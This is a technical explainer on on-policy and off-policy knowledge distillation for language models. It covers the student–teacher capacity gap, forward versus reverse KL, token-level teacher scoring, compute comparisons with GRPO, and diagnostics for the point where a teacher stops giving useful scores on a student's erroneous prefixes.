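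Changing the loss can improve distillation even without student-written text. *DistillLens* (2026) used fixed teacher outputs and reached an average overlap with reference answers of 21.1, compared with 17.2 for standard forward-KL distillation. It also reduced exposure bias. Poor results from off-policy distillation therefore do not prove that the student needs to train on its own text.

### Small students and strong teachers

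A student may also do badly because it can't reproduce the teacher's distribution even on the teacher's own prefixes. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten students on solutions to problems from the 7,500-problem MATH training set. One comparison used long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview and short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Another used solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter teacher. These are the average scores of the Qwen2.5 students on five mathematics benchmarks:

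| Student parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The smallest students did better with short solutions and the smaller teacher, while the larger students did better with long solutions and the larger teacher. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites later work in which even a little long-form data sharply reduced small students' performance. Since the long solutions supplied more target tokens, the number of tokens doesn't determine how much a student gains.

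The table doesn't include the students' scores before training. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) added them in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, using the same public code and data, and found that distillation had made the student worse in most cases. The comparison therefore largely showed which solutions did less damage. Besides capacity, they list forgetting, an unfamiliar style and teacher solutions that were worse than the student's original training data as possible causes. On one benchmark, runs with fewer parameter updates lost less accuracy, which suggests that excessive training contributed.

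They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers beat the students by more than 30 points on average, and used every correct solution from each teacher. The earlier data had kept only problems that both teachers solved, which removed much of the stronger teacher's advantage. In the comparison of a 72-billion-parameter teacher with a 14-billion one, distillation consistently helped on 11 tasks. Eight of these showed some sign of a capacity gap, meaning that the smallest students learned more from the weaker teacher. In the comparison of long and short solutions, only 2 of 10 tasks showed any sign of a gap. On tasks where the teachers' own scores differed greatly, the stronger teacher produced equal or better students, mainly because it supplied more correct solutions. Most results come from single runs on small test sets, although repeating four tasks with three random seeds didn't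 change the conclusions.

These experiments can't fully separate capacity from coverage, because they test students on text the students write themselves. A 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues, which Song and Zheng summarize, avoids this problem by distilling models on ordinary English text and measuring their loss on more text of the same kind, so the student never has to continue its own writing. With the student's size and training budget fixed, better teachers helped up to a point, then made the student worse. Missing coverage can't explain the decline. The best teacher also changed with the training budget, so a student that seems too small may partly be undertrained.

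The student's knowledge of the subject also matters. Li and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics had a much smaller gap between long and short solutions than a general model of the same size.

### Checks on a training run

The easiest check is to test the student before and after distillation with the same prompts and sampling settings. If accuracy has fallen, the trainer should try fewer updates or a lower learning rate before attributing the drop to the teacher text's coverage or the student's capacity.

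The next step is to compare loss on held-out teacher text with accuracy on the student's own answers at several checkpoints. If the loss keeps falling while accuracy stalls, the student is getting better at predicting the teacher without getting better at the task. The teacher text may not cover the student's mistakes, or the continued drop in loss may come from learning the teacher's phrasing.

One can tell the causes apart by measuring the per-position KL between teacher and student on teacher-written answers and on student-written answers to the same held-out problems. Both measurements should use the same direction of KL, so they should be computed from the full next-token distributions, not just the sampled tokens.

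| KL on teacher text | KL on student text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The student copies the teacher well, so check the teacher's own accuracy |
| Low | Rises along the answer | Missing coverage, or a teacher that is unreliable on student text |
| Low on training text, high on held-out text | High | Too few teacher examples |
| High even on training text | High | A student that is too small, or too little training |

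The tester can also plot accuracy against answer length. If errors that ruin the answer occur at a constant rate, a student that gets 80% right at 1,000 tokens should get $0.8^4$, or 41%, at 4,000. A result of 20% would mean that errors become more frequent later in the answer, but 41% wouldn't show that they compound. The problems need to be of similar difficulty, because students tend to write more on hard ones. Sums with 10, 20 or 40 terms would work, since adding terms makes the answer longer without changing the kind of step.

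*A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists irrelevant retrieved text and positions beyond those seen in training among the other things that can make errors build up in long answers. If the student's KL also rises late in teacher-written answers, length itself is probably part of the problem. Answers cut off at the token limit need a separate count, because they fail whether or not the reasoning was sound.

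The most direct test is to train two copies of the student from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts, loss and number of tokens, and with the same teacher's next-token distributions as targets. One copy trains on teacher-written answers and the other on answers the student wrote before training. If the second copy does better, the teacher-written text did not cover the student's mistakes. If neither improves, the next step is to repeat the teacher-text run with a larger student. A clear gain, along with a lower KL on teacher text, would suggest that the original student was too small.

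## Training on the student's own samples with teacher scores

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores each token of text that the student wrote. If the student writes 7 × 8 = 54, the token 54 gets its own score. Two papers brought the idea to language models. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard et al., 2023) proposed a flexible training loop called generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), and *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong et al., 2023) derived a policy gradient for the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's distributions over whole answers. Thinking Machines published a simpler recipe in 2025 that is a good starting point.

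### The algorithm

1. Fine-tune the student on teacher-written answers until it makes reasonable attempts of its own.
2. Sample rollouts from the current student and record the log-probability it gave each token. Thinking Machines uses 64 prompts per batch and 4 rollouts per prompt by default.
3. Run the teacher over each rollout to get its log-probability for every token the student wrote. This takes one pass, and the teacher writes nothing.
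4. Set each token's advantage to the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
5. Update the student with the policy gradient, then return to step 2.

The update treats the advantages as fixed numbers and moves the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N}A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad A_t=\log_2\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

GRPO uses the same sum but gives all $N$ tokens the same advantage. Reinforcement-learning code often includes a penalty for drift from a reference model, and Lu notes that in such code, switching to on-policy distillation can take a one-line change that replaces the reference model with the teacher.

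The warm-up matters because the update acts on tokens that the student samples. If the student never samples the teacher's method, no score can reinforce it. Imitating teacher text first gives that method some probability of being sampled. The amount of warm-up data varies widely. Thinking Machines fine-tuned on 400,000 prompts before its main experiment. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) used 20,000 teacher solutions to prepare a 4-billion-parameter student that could already follow instructions, then sampled four rollouts for each of 50,000 other prompts.

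Teacher scoring adds computation to each rollout. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the floating-point operations per generated token. For a student with $N_s$ parameters, GRPO needs about $10N_s$, of which $2N_s$ generate the token, $2N_s$ recompute its log-probability and $6N_s$ update the model. Scoring by a teacher with $N_t$ parameters adds $2N_t$. An 8-billion-parameter student with a 32-billion-parameter teacher therefore needs 1.8 times as many operations per token as under GRPO, and a 1.7-billion-parameter student with the same teacher needs 4.8 times as many.

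The extra time is usually smaller, because the teacher can score all the tokens of a finished rollout in parallel, while the student has to generate them one by one. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), replacing a single 4-billion-parameter teacher with three frozen models, one of them twice as large, lengthened a training step by 20%, from 868 to 1,043 seconds.

### Three tokens with numbers

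Suppose the student writes "7 × 8 is 54 and" in the middle of the example answer. These are the last three tokens:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1 |
| 54 | 1/4 | 1/256 | −6 |
| and | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1 |

The wrong product gets by far the largest penalty. The word "is" also gets a penalty, but only because this teacher gives a higher probability to an equals sign. The word "and" gets a positive score even though the working is now wrong, because the teacher scores it as a continuation of what the student has written. Under GRPO with a group of eight, all three tokens would get −1/8 if this answer failed and exactly one other succeeded.

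The effect on the student's next attempt depends on the probabilities it gave the other answers. Suppose it gave "56" probability 1/2, and "54" and "58" 1/4 each. If the update acts directly on the three logits with a step size of 0.1, the score of −6 lowers the logit for "54" by 0.45 and raises those for "56" and "58" by 0.3 and 0.15. The probability of "54" falls from 25% to 14%, and that of "56" rises from 50% to 60%. But the probability of "58", which is also wrong, rises slightly too, to 26%.

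Song and Zheng point out that penalizing a token doesn't identify a good replacement, because the other logits rise in proportion to the probability the student already gave them. If the student had initially given the right product a probability of one in a million, this penalty would hardly have raised it.

### Forward or reverse KL

The token scores above estimate the reverse KL. Using the forward KL on student text instead requires the teacher's distribution, or a token sampled from the teacher, at every prefix.

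The two directions of KL divergence lead to different students when the student is too small to copy the teacher. Suppose a problem has two good methods, and the teacher uses each about half the time and writes nonsense once in 1,000 answers. One student nearly always uses the first method, with the other method and nonsense each appearing once in 1,000 answers. Another uses both methods equally but writes nonsense in a fifth of its answers. The forward KL is 4.0 bits for the one-method student and 0.3 for the other, so minimising it selects the student that often writes nonsense. The reverse KL is 1.0 bits for the one-method student and 1.3 for the other, so minimising it selects the student with one reliable method. This is why Gu and colleagues chose the reverse direction for small students.

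Agarwal and colleagues compared forward KL, reverse KL and several intermediate divergences on news summarization. Moving from forward to reverse KL made the student's summaries less diverse, but often better when sampled at a temperature of 1. The differences in quality shrank at lower temperatures. The researchers also tested translation and arithmetic, and found that the best divergence depended on the task.

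### One token, a few or the whole vocabulary

*On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes scoring only the sampled token as the most widely adopted variant. It requires only one number from the teacher per position, but its main drawback is noise. In the example above, suppose the teacher gives "54" and "58" a probability of 1/256 each and "56" the rest. Training on the teacher's full distribution would correct both wrong products at once. With the same step size, "54" and "58" would both fall to 21.7% and "56" would rise to 56.5%. Sampling single tokens gives the same logit changes on average, but any one sample can raise "58" instead of lowering it.

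A baseline can reduce this noise without requiring the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The average advantage at a prefix is the negative reverse KL, which is −2.5 bits here. Subtracting it changes the score for "54" from −6 to −3.5 and for "56" from +1 to +3.5, without changing the expected gradient. Song and Zheng describe a version that estimates the average from the student's most likely tokens.

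Scoring the student's top $k$ tokens lies between the two extremes, but the result depends on how the remaining tokens are treated. Suppose the student splits nearly all its probability evenly between two tokens, and the teacher gives each of them only 1/200. If the trainer keeps only these two and rescales both models' probabilities to sum to 1, each token has probability one half under both models, so the KL is zero and the student receives no correction. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) keeps 16 tokens but rescales only the weights in the average, not the log-probabilities. In this example, the loss would then be 6.6 bits. Song and Zheng also describe methods that add a sampled correction for the missing tokens, which restores the full gradient on average.

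The one-token version can't be implemented by treating the student's log-probability minus the teacher's as an ordinary loss and differentiating it. The teacher's term disappears because it doesn't depend on the student's parameters, leaving only the gradient of the student's log-probability, which averages zero over the student's own samples. The code can instead use the difference as a fixed advantage. It can also differentiate half the square of the difference, as in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which works because the derivative is the difference times the gradient of the student's log-probability.

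### The student's own samples or a mixture

At each step, GKD trains on fresh student rollouts with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise on answers from a fixed dataset. Agarwal and colleagues tested $\lambda$ values of 0, 0.5 and 1 with T5 models, using a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 million to 800 million. Training entirely on student text generally did best. Averaged over the student sizes, its gain over the starting student was 2.1 times that of standard distillation in summarization, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic.

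Gu and colleagues sample each token of an answer from a mixture of the teacher's distribution (20%) and the student's (80%). They did this because small students sometimes produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly. Once a phrase has repeated several times, another repetition is easy to predict, so the teacher may well give it a high probability.

The mixture makes scoring take more compute, because the teacher has to run alongside the student as each token is generated. The text also no longer comes from the student alone, and correcting for this exactly requires multiplying together one weight per token. With a 20% mixture, each weight is at most 1.25, but the product of 4,000 of them could reach $10^{387}$. Gu and colleagues therefore keep only the current token's weight, which makes the correction less noisy but no longer exact.

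### A discount of zero

With the advantage in step 4, each token answers only for its own score. A discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 would make it answer for later scores too:

$$A_t^{(\gamma)}=\sum_{s=t}^{N}\gamma^{\,s-t}\log_2\frac{\pi_T(y_s\mid x,y_{<s})}{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x,y_{<s})}.$$

If the three tokens in the example ended the answer, their advantages would be:

| Token | $\gamma=0$ | $\gamma=0.5$ | $\gamma=1$ |
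|---|---|---|---|
| is | −1 | −3.75 | −6 |
| 54 | −6 | −5.5 | −5 |
| and | +1 | +1 | +1 |

A discount of zero is simple and lets the trainer score unfinished rollouts, but it leaves out how a token affects later scores. If the student can begin the example problem with algebra or with trial and error, and the teacher gives both the same probability, the opening choice gets a score of zero either way. This holds even if the student makes many more mistakes after starting with trial and error, and so disagrees with the teacher far more later on. Song and Zheng report a proof that token-by-token scores can give an early decision no credit even when the gradient for the whole answer would change it.

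MiniLLM sums the scores of all later tokens and, for the current token, computes the exact average over the vocabulary. The full sum is noisy and favours short answers. If the reverse KL averages 0.1 bits per token, the first token of a 4,000-token answer has an expected total of −400 bits, compared with −40 bits for a 400-token answer. Gu and colleagues saw students drift towards empty responses and corrected for this by averaging the scores of the remaining tokens instead of summing them.

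Lu found no gain from discount factors above zero. A later method described in Song and Zheng's survey worked better with an intermediate discount factor than with zero, which ignores future scores, or one, which counts them in full. With a factor of one, the student's distribution quickly collapsed onto a few choices. Zero is therefore a reasonable default, though it hasn't been shown to be optimal.

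### Reading the reported speed-ups

Four figures appear often in discussions of on-policy distillation, and each has a different baseline:

| Reported saving | Compared with | Cost outside the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times fewer GPU-hours (Qwen3) | A reinforcement-learning run from the same checkpoint | Training the teacher |
| 9 to 30 times less compute (Thinking Machines) | An extrapolated fine-tuning run | Training the teacher and the shared warm-up |
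| 7 to 10 times fewer steps (Thinking Machines) | The reinforcement-learning run that produced the teacher | That same run |
| 50 to 100 times less compute (Thinking Machines) | The same run, with longer contexts and larger batches | That same run |

The first comes from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's Qwen models. The report compares two ways of further training an 8-billion-parameter student that had already trained on teacher text, using only mathematics and coding prompts. Reinforcement learning raised the student's AIME'24 score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation, which matched the teacher's logits, reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. Distillation also scored higher on the other five benchmarks.

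This is strong evidence for distillation when a developer already has a suitable teacher. Both runs were actually carried out, from the same starting point, and the saving at equal accuracy may be more than tenfold because distillation reached a higher accuracy. However, the 1,800 hours leave out the training of the teacher. The possible teachers, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, had each gone through a four-stage process that included reinforcement learning. The Qwen team also measured the chance of getting at least one right answer in 64 tries, which rose from 90.0% to 93.3% after distillation and stayed at 90.0% after reinforcement learning. This could mean that the teacher added solutions the student couldn't find, but the rise amounts to only one problem on a 30-problem test.

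The other three figures come from Thinking Machines, which ran the experiments on Tinker, a training service it sells. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the method, though it has published recipes that let others repeat the work.

In Lu's replication of the Qwen3 result, on-policy distillation raised the student's AIME'24 score from 60% to 70% using $1.66\times10^{20}$ operations, split about evenly between student and teacher. Lu estimated that further fine-tuning would need $1.5\times10^{21}$ operations for the student alone, 9 times as many. Including the operations the teacher would use to write the extra answers raises the ratio to 30.

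Nobody ran that longer fine-tuning. Lu assumed that each fivefold increase in prompts would keep adding 10 points. The ratio of 9 would fall to about 6 if each increase added 12 points, and rise to about 15 if it added 8. The compute listed for the 2-million-prompt run is four times that of the 400,000-prompt warm-up, so it apparently covers only the additional 1.6 million prompts. Including the warm-up in the totals for both methods reduces the ratios from 9 and 30 to about 3.4 and 4.4. Lu also overstated distillation's compute by counting a 32-billion-parameter teacher when the one used had 8 billion. With the smaller teacher's compute, the ratio of 9 becomes about 15.

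None of these ratios comes from a measured comparison with reinforcement learning. Lu estimated that fine-tuning on 2 million prompts would take about as much compute as the Qwen team's 17,920 GPU-hours, but this estimate depends on assumptions about the hardware and software.

### Searching for a policy and copying it

Lu ran a more controlled test to measure the effect of denser feedback. He trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics, using a rank-128 adapter, and then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME'24 score in under 10 steps, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70.

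The 50- to 100-fold reduction in compute includes this reduction in steps. Dividing the first range by the second implies that each step also took roughly 5 to 14 times less compute, which Lu attributes to shorter contexts and smaller batches. Contexts could be shorter because the teacher can score an unfinished rollout, whereas reinforcement learning needs rollouts that reach a final answer. The token scores also gave a less noisy gradient, which allowed smaller batches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the same two ranges as a general comparison between self-distillation and GRPO. It mentions the shorter contexts and smaller batches, but not that the teacher in Lu's test came from an earlier reinforcement-learning run.

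That earlier run affects what the comparison can show, because reinforcement learning had to find a better policy by trying variations and keeping those that earned rewards, while distillation only had to copy the policy this search had found. Similarly, in the earlier memorization task, a learner needs hundreds of guesses to find the number, but someone who knows it can pass it on at once. Lu also describes reinforcement learning as using most of its compute on search and little on the updates themselves. In this test, a developer who wants the teacher's policy already has it after 70 steps, so copying it back into the base model only uses more compute.

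An experimenter could isolate the effect of supervision density by training two students with the same teacher. One student would get a score for each token, and the other would get only the sum of those scores for the whole answer. Any difference in learning speed would then come from how finely the trainer divided the feedback, since both students would benefit from the same completed search.

Copying helps when a teacher already exists and has something the student lacks. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data. This raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distilling from the original Qwen3-8B then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%. Recovering the lost behaviour required no new search, because the original model still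 had it.

### Why thousands of times more bits gave 7 to 10 times fewer steps

A teacher's scores on a 4,000-token answer carry thousands of times more information than an outcome reward by the usual count, yet the copying test needed only 7 to 10 times fewer steps. These ratios need not agree, because one compares information per answer and the other compares training steps.

Each step uses a whole batch, so reinforcement learning with 256 rollouts can collect up to 256 bits before it updates the model. A larger batch can also compensate for a noisy signal, so some of the advantage of dense feedback appears as fewer rollouts per step. The 50-to-100-fold compute saving is therefore somewhat closer to a comparison of bits, but it also includes the effect of shorter contexts.

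The size of a safe update also limits the gain. If the student needs at least 8 steps to reach the teacher's policy even with a perfect gradient, more information cannot reduce 70 steps by more than a factor of 9. Many of the 4,000 scores also repeat one another, as when the teacher gives a low score to the same habit of phrasing on every line.

The student may also need very little information to improve. Morris and colleagues achieved a large part of the gain from reinforcement learning with a 208-bit adapter. If the useful change is that small, a few hundred rollouts could supply enough bits with either teacher scores or outcome rewards, and training time would depend on how quickly the algorithm can use them.

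### Distillation from a single prompt

Lu repeated the copying test with one randomly chosen problem, a limit involving cube roots. The student trained on it for 20 steps with 256 rollouts per step, or 5,120 scored answers, and came close to the teacher's AIME'24 score. Reinforcement learning on one problem often teaches the model to memorize the answer. In distillation, each rollout takes a somewhat different path, so the teacher scores the student's tokens in thousands of different contexts.

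Liu and colleagues found a related pattern when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on eight different sets of mathematics problems. After on-policy distillation, the student's average on three competition tests was between 15% and 18% for every set, even when neither the student nor a 4-billion-parameter teacher had solved any problem in the set. After GRPO, the average ranged from 11.9% to 20.5%. Much of what the student learned from the teacher apparently didn't depend on the specific problems. Lu's result is therefore encouraging for someone with few prompts, but it doesn't show that one prompt can teach every skill the teacher has.

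### Independent tests in 2026

Liu and colleagues, mostly at Salesforce, tested both the copying result and the broader claim that training takes less compute with a stronger teacher. They first had a language model read 406 preprints on on-policy distillation. Seventy of them compared GRPO with distillation from a separate teacher at least as large as the student. Three of those 70 claimed that distillation took less compute, but none measured the saving in floating-point operations.

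The copying result held up with a 4-billion-parameter base model, which reached 33.9% on the three competition tests after $10.1\times10^{18}$ operations of GRPO. Copying the trained model back into the base took $1.62\times10^{18}$ operations with eight rollouts per prompt and $0.2\times10^{18}$ with one, or about 6 and 50 times less compute. Nearly all the difference between 6 and 50 comes from using an eighth as many rollouts. GRPO can't use a single rollout per prompt because it needs a group of them to calculate its baseline. Copying was also efficient with a larger student, on coding problems and with a model from another family. These comparisons all exclude the compute used to produce the teacher.

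Teachers with a different training history did much worse. When both methods used eight rollouts per prompt, GRPO generally reached higher accuracy for the same compute than distillation from ready-made Qwen3 teachers with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On coding problems, GRPO reached 46.4% with $0.6\times10^{18}$ operations. Distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 36.7% after $45.7\times10^{18}$ operations, and a 32-billion-parameter teacher did even worse. The students' answers also tended to grow until they hit the length limit. Gernitis had found a similar ranking in a much smaller experiment.

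Liu and colleagues selected problems that the student failed in all 32 attempts but the 4-billion-parameter teacher solved more than 60% of the time. GRPO still did better on held-out problems of the same kind. The outcome reward was probably weak but not absent, because a student can fail 32 times and still have a pass rate of several percent.

Giving distillation and GRPO the same number of rollouts favours GRPO, since distillation can work with one. When Liu and colleagues used one rollout for distillation and matched compute instead, distillation from an external teacher beat GRPO on mathematics but had no advantage on coding problems or mixtures of subjects.

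These results are hard to reconcile with the Qwen team's tenfold saving. The Qwen student had already trained on text from related teachers, which may have made the later scores easier to use. But Liu and colleagues also tested students with a warm-up, including one trained on text from its own teacher, and GRPO still did better. Counting operations may also overstate a large teacher's share of the compute compared with measuring GPU-hours, but that can't explain why students of external teachers stopped at lower accuracy. For now, the tenfold saving is best read as a result for one family of models and one training pipeline.

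Distillation saved compute overall when it combined several specialists into one student. Liu and colleagues trained one specialist in mathematics and another in coding from the same base model, using $10.7\times10^{18}$ operations. Distilling both into a single student, with each specialist scoring the student's samples in its own subject, took another $0.55\times10^{18}$. Even with the specialists' training included, this took 42% fewer operations than GRPO on the mixed subjects needed to reach the same accuracy. With four subjects, the saving was 31.6%.

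## Checking the teacher on the student's mistakes

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own prefixes, so the teacher has to predict the next token of text that it would rarely write. Suppose the student writes 7 × 8 = 54 at token 900 of the example answer and builds on it in the remaining 3,100 tokens. The teacher still supplies 4,000 scores, but those after token 900 measure how well each token continues a faulty calculation. A token can do that perfectly without bringing the answer closer to the right result.

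In Lu's ice-cube example, the teacher didn't penalize the wrong final answer, but it did penalize the words that led to it. If a teacher misses the point where the reasoning goes wrong, its later scores may never make up for the miss. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "prefix failure" for text that contains errors and can't lead to the right solution unless the model retracts part of it.

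### What the teacher predicts after a wrong step

After the student writes 7 × 8 = 54, the teacher can carry on from 54, as most text does after a calculation, or start a correction with a word such as "Wait". Suppose the teacher gives each option probability 1/2, while the student gives "Wait" 1/1,000 and carrying on the rest. The forward KL is then 4.0 bits, nearly all due to "Wait", and the reverse KL is 1.0 bit, nearly all due to carrying on. For the same step size, training on the forward KL raises the student's logit for "Wait" about 70 times as much as training on the reverse KL does.

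Jiang and colleagues see a problem with both directions. The forward KL pushes the student hard towards text it almost never writes, which can make training unstable, while the reverse KL mostly adjusts how the student continues its error. Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *O2PD*, measured how slowly the reverse KL introduces tokens that the student rarely considers. Of the positions where the student and teacher initially shared fewer than 30% of their most likely tokens, 87.3% were still below 30% after training, and none had reached 60%.

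A correction also takes more than one word. After "Wait", the teacher might write "7 × 8 is 56", but it never scores that continuation because the student's rollout doesn't contain "Wait". At the student's next wrong token, the teacher may favor "Wait" again. This repeatedly trains the student to begin a correction but not to finish one. Jiang and colleagues argue that changing the weights in the loss can't solve this, because the text that needs scoring isn't in the rollout.

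Their argument applies to a single fixed rollout. Once the student sometimes writes "Wait", new rollouts will contain some attempted corrections, which the teacher can score. The difficulty is therefore greatest early in training, and that stage could last a long time with the reverse KL.

In a repetition loop, like those that Gu and colleagues saw in small students, the teacher and student give the next token nearly the same probability, so the signal almost vanishes. If the student's probability is 0.99 and the teacher's is 0.98, the token's score is about −0.01 bits, even though the answer is worthless.

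### Letting the teacher finish the answer

A direct way to test a teacher is to cut the student's answers short and let the teacher complete them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with two pairs of models in *Meet Students Where They Are*. The Qwen3-4B teacher continued answers by Qwen3-4B-Base, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B continued answers by the 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same series. The table gives the average accuracy on five sets of competition problems, with 16 samples per problem.

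| Share of the student's answer provided | Qwen3-4B teacher | DeepSeek 7B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 46.6% |
| 25% | 32.8% | 40.3% |
| 50% | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| 75% | 24.8% | 37.7% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 36.5% |
| Student working alone | 12.5% | 29.6% |

Some decline in the teacher's accuracy is unavoidable, because a teacher given the student's entire answer has nothing left to write and can only match the student's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a student continuing its own unfinished answers keeps its usual accuracy wherever they are cut, because the result is just another sample from the student. The teacher's lead over the student is therefore a more useful measure than the teacher's accuracy alone. Qwen3-4B's lead falls from 48.5 points to 20.3 after a quarter of the student's answer and to 9.9 after 90%. The DeepSeek teacher's lead falls from 17.1 points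 to 10.7 and then 6.9 at the same points.

Zhang and colleagues didn't compare these results with results from teacher-written prefixes, so they don't claim to have separated the effect of the student's text from that of its length. The sampling argument partly makes up for the missing comparison, since a teacher continuing its own unfinished answers would keep its usual accuracy. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain a drop of 28 points within the first quarter. Unfamiliar style may explain some of it, because Qwen3-4B-Base lacks the later training that shaped how the teacher sets out its working.

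Zu and colleagues ran the test in both directions on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A Qwen3-1.7B student solved 73.8% of them alone and a Qwen3-4B teacher solved 85.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell as it received more of the student's text, and the student's rose as it received more of the teacher's. Given complete answers, the two models would swap scores, so the teacher's accuracy had to fall overall and the student's had to rise. How early the teacher's accuracy falls is more informative. Zu and colleagues treat the first 20% of an answer as reliable, but in Zhang and colleagues' test Qwen3-4B had lost more than half its lead by the 25% mark. The length of the reliable part evidently depends on the models and the problems.

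Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, separated right student answers from wrong ones. Their teacher was the same model as the student, with a reference solution added to its prompt. On four mathematics datasets, the teacher's average accuracy fell as it received more of a wrong answer, and stayed level or rose as it received more of a right one. Complete answers would again force the teacher's accuracy to 0% if wrong and 100% if right. The decline is still notable because the teacher had the reference solution in its prompt.

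### Training KL can fall along with accuracy

A trainer who watches only the training loss may not notice prefix failure. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, distilled Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B on 904 competition problems that the student solved at most 75% of the time. The KL on training rollouts kept falling, but accuracy on AIME 2024 usually fell too. When they updated all the student's parameters, accuracy dropped from 46.7% to 36.7% with the reverse KL and from 40.0% to 30.0% with the forward KL. In a third version, built on a standard training library, accuracy changed by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points across three random seeds.

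Yang and colleagues report that all eight configurations they counted lost accuracy, with a sign test giving p = 0.0078. That overstates the evidence against on-policy distillation, because one of the eight used an accuracy reward with no teacher and another imitated reference solutions. Without those two, the count is six out of six and p is about 0.03. The test also treats the configurations as independent, although the five in the main comparison shared the same 30 test problems. The untrained student's score varied between 40.0% and 46.7% across measurements. On AIME 2025, two of the trained students each gained 3.3 points, or one problem.

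Training with the same library code raised a Qwen2.5-0.5B student's accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2% on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, so a fault in the code is unlikely. But this comparison changed the student, the teacher and the difficulty together, so it doesn't show that wrong prefixes caused the losses in accuracy. The experiment gives good reason to monitor accuracy on held-out problems, but only indirect evidence about why accuracy fell.

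### Overlap between teacher and student

Completing answers takes a lot of computation, so trainers often also track the overlap between the two models' predictions. At each position, the overlap is the share of the teacher's $k$ most likely tokens that are also among the student's $k$ most likely. If 10 of the top 16 match, the overlap is 0.63. When Zu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B using standard on-policy distillation from a Qwen3-4B teacher that had been trained with reinforcement learning, the average overlap rose from about 0.61 to 0.68.

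A rise in agreement over training steps usually means that the student is becoming more like the teacher, but a rise from the beginning of an answer to the end may show that the teacher's predictions are following the student's text. Zu and colleagues found the lowest overlap and the highest KL in the first fifth of the answer, although the teacher completes answers most accurately from there. In *Pass the Baton*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the gap between teacher and student narrows as an answer goes on, and they concluded that the student's text increasingly determines what the teacher predicts.

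### A diagnostic procedure

The steps below measure both the teacher's lead and the overlap. They need problems with checkable answers and a teacher that can generate text.

1. Sample one student answer to each of about 200 held-out problems and grade it. Use the same prompts and temperature as in training.
2. Cut each answer at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of its length, and let the teacher finish it four times from each cut. This takes 4,000 completions. With 200 problems, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is at most 3.5 points.
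3. Grade the completions strictly and give them enough room to finish. In one of Yang and colleagues' evaluations, an apparent gain of 11.7 points shrank to 0.8 when they required a properly marked final answer. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, even their untrained student scored zero.
4. Subtract the student's accuracy from the teacher's at each cut and plot the difference against the prefix length.
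5. Repeat the plot for right and wrong student answers separately. An early drop on wrong answers alone points to errors, while an early drop on both suggests that the student's style or format is unfamiliar to the teacher.
6. Run both models over the complete student answers, and average the overlap of their top 16 tokens within each fifth of the answer.
7. Repeat these measurements at a few checkpoints, along with accuracy on held-out problems. If KL and accuracy both fall, stop and look at the later parts of the wrong answers.

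The lead and the overlap are easiest to interpret together:

| Teacher's lead | Overlap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Low | The teacher can help, but the student rarely considers the tokens it favours |
| Large | High | The models differ at a small number of important tokens |
| Small | High | The teacher is following the student's text |
| Small | Low | The models disagree, but the teacher's choices are hardly better |

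In the running example, the student's accuracy is 12.5%. If the teacher reaches the correct answer 60% of the time when continuing from 1,000 tokens of student text, but only 15% of the time from 3,000, its lead over the student falls from 47.5 percentage points to 2.5. High overlap in the last quarter would then be a reason to stop training on that quarter.

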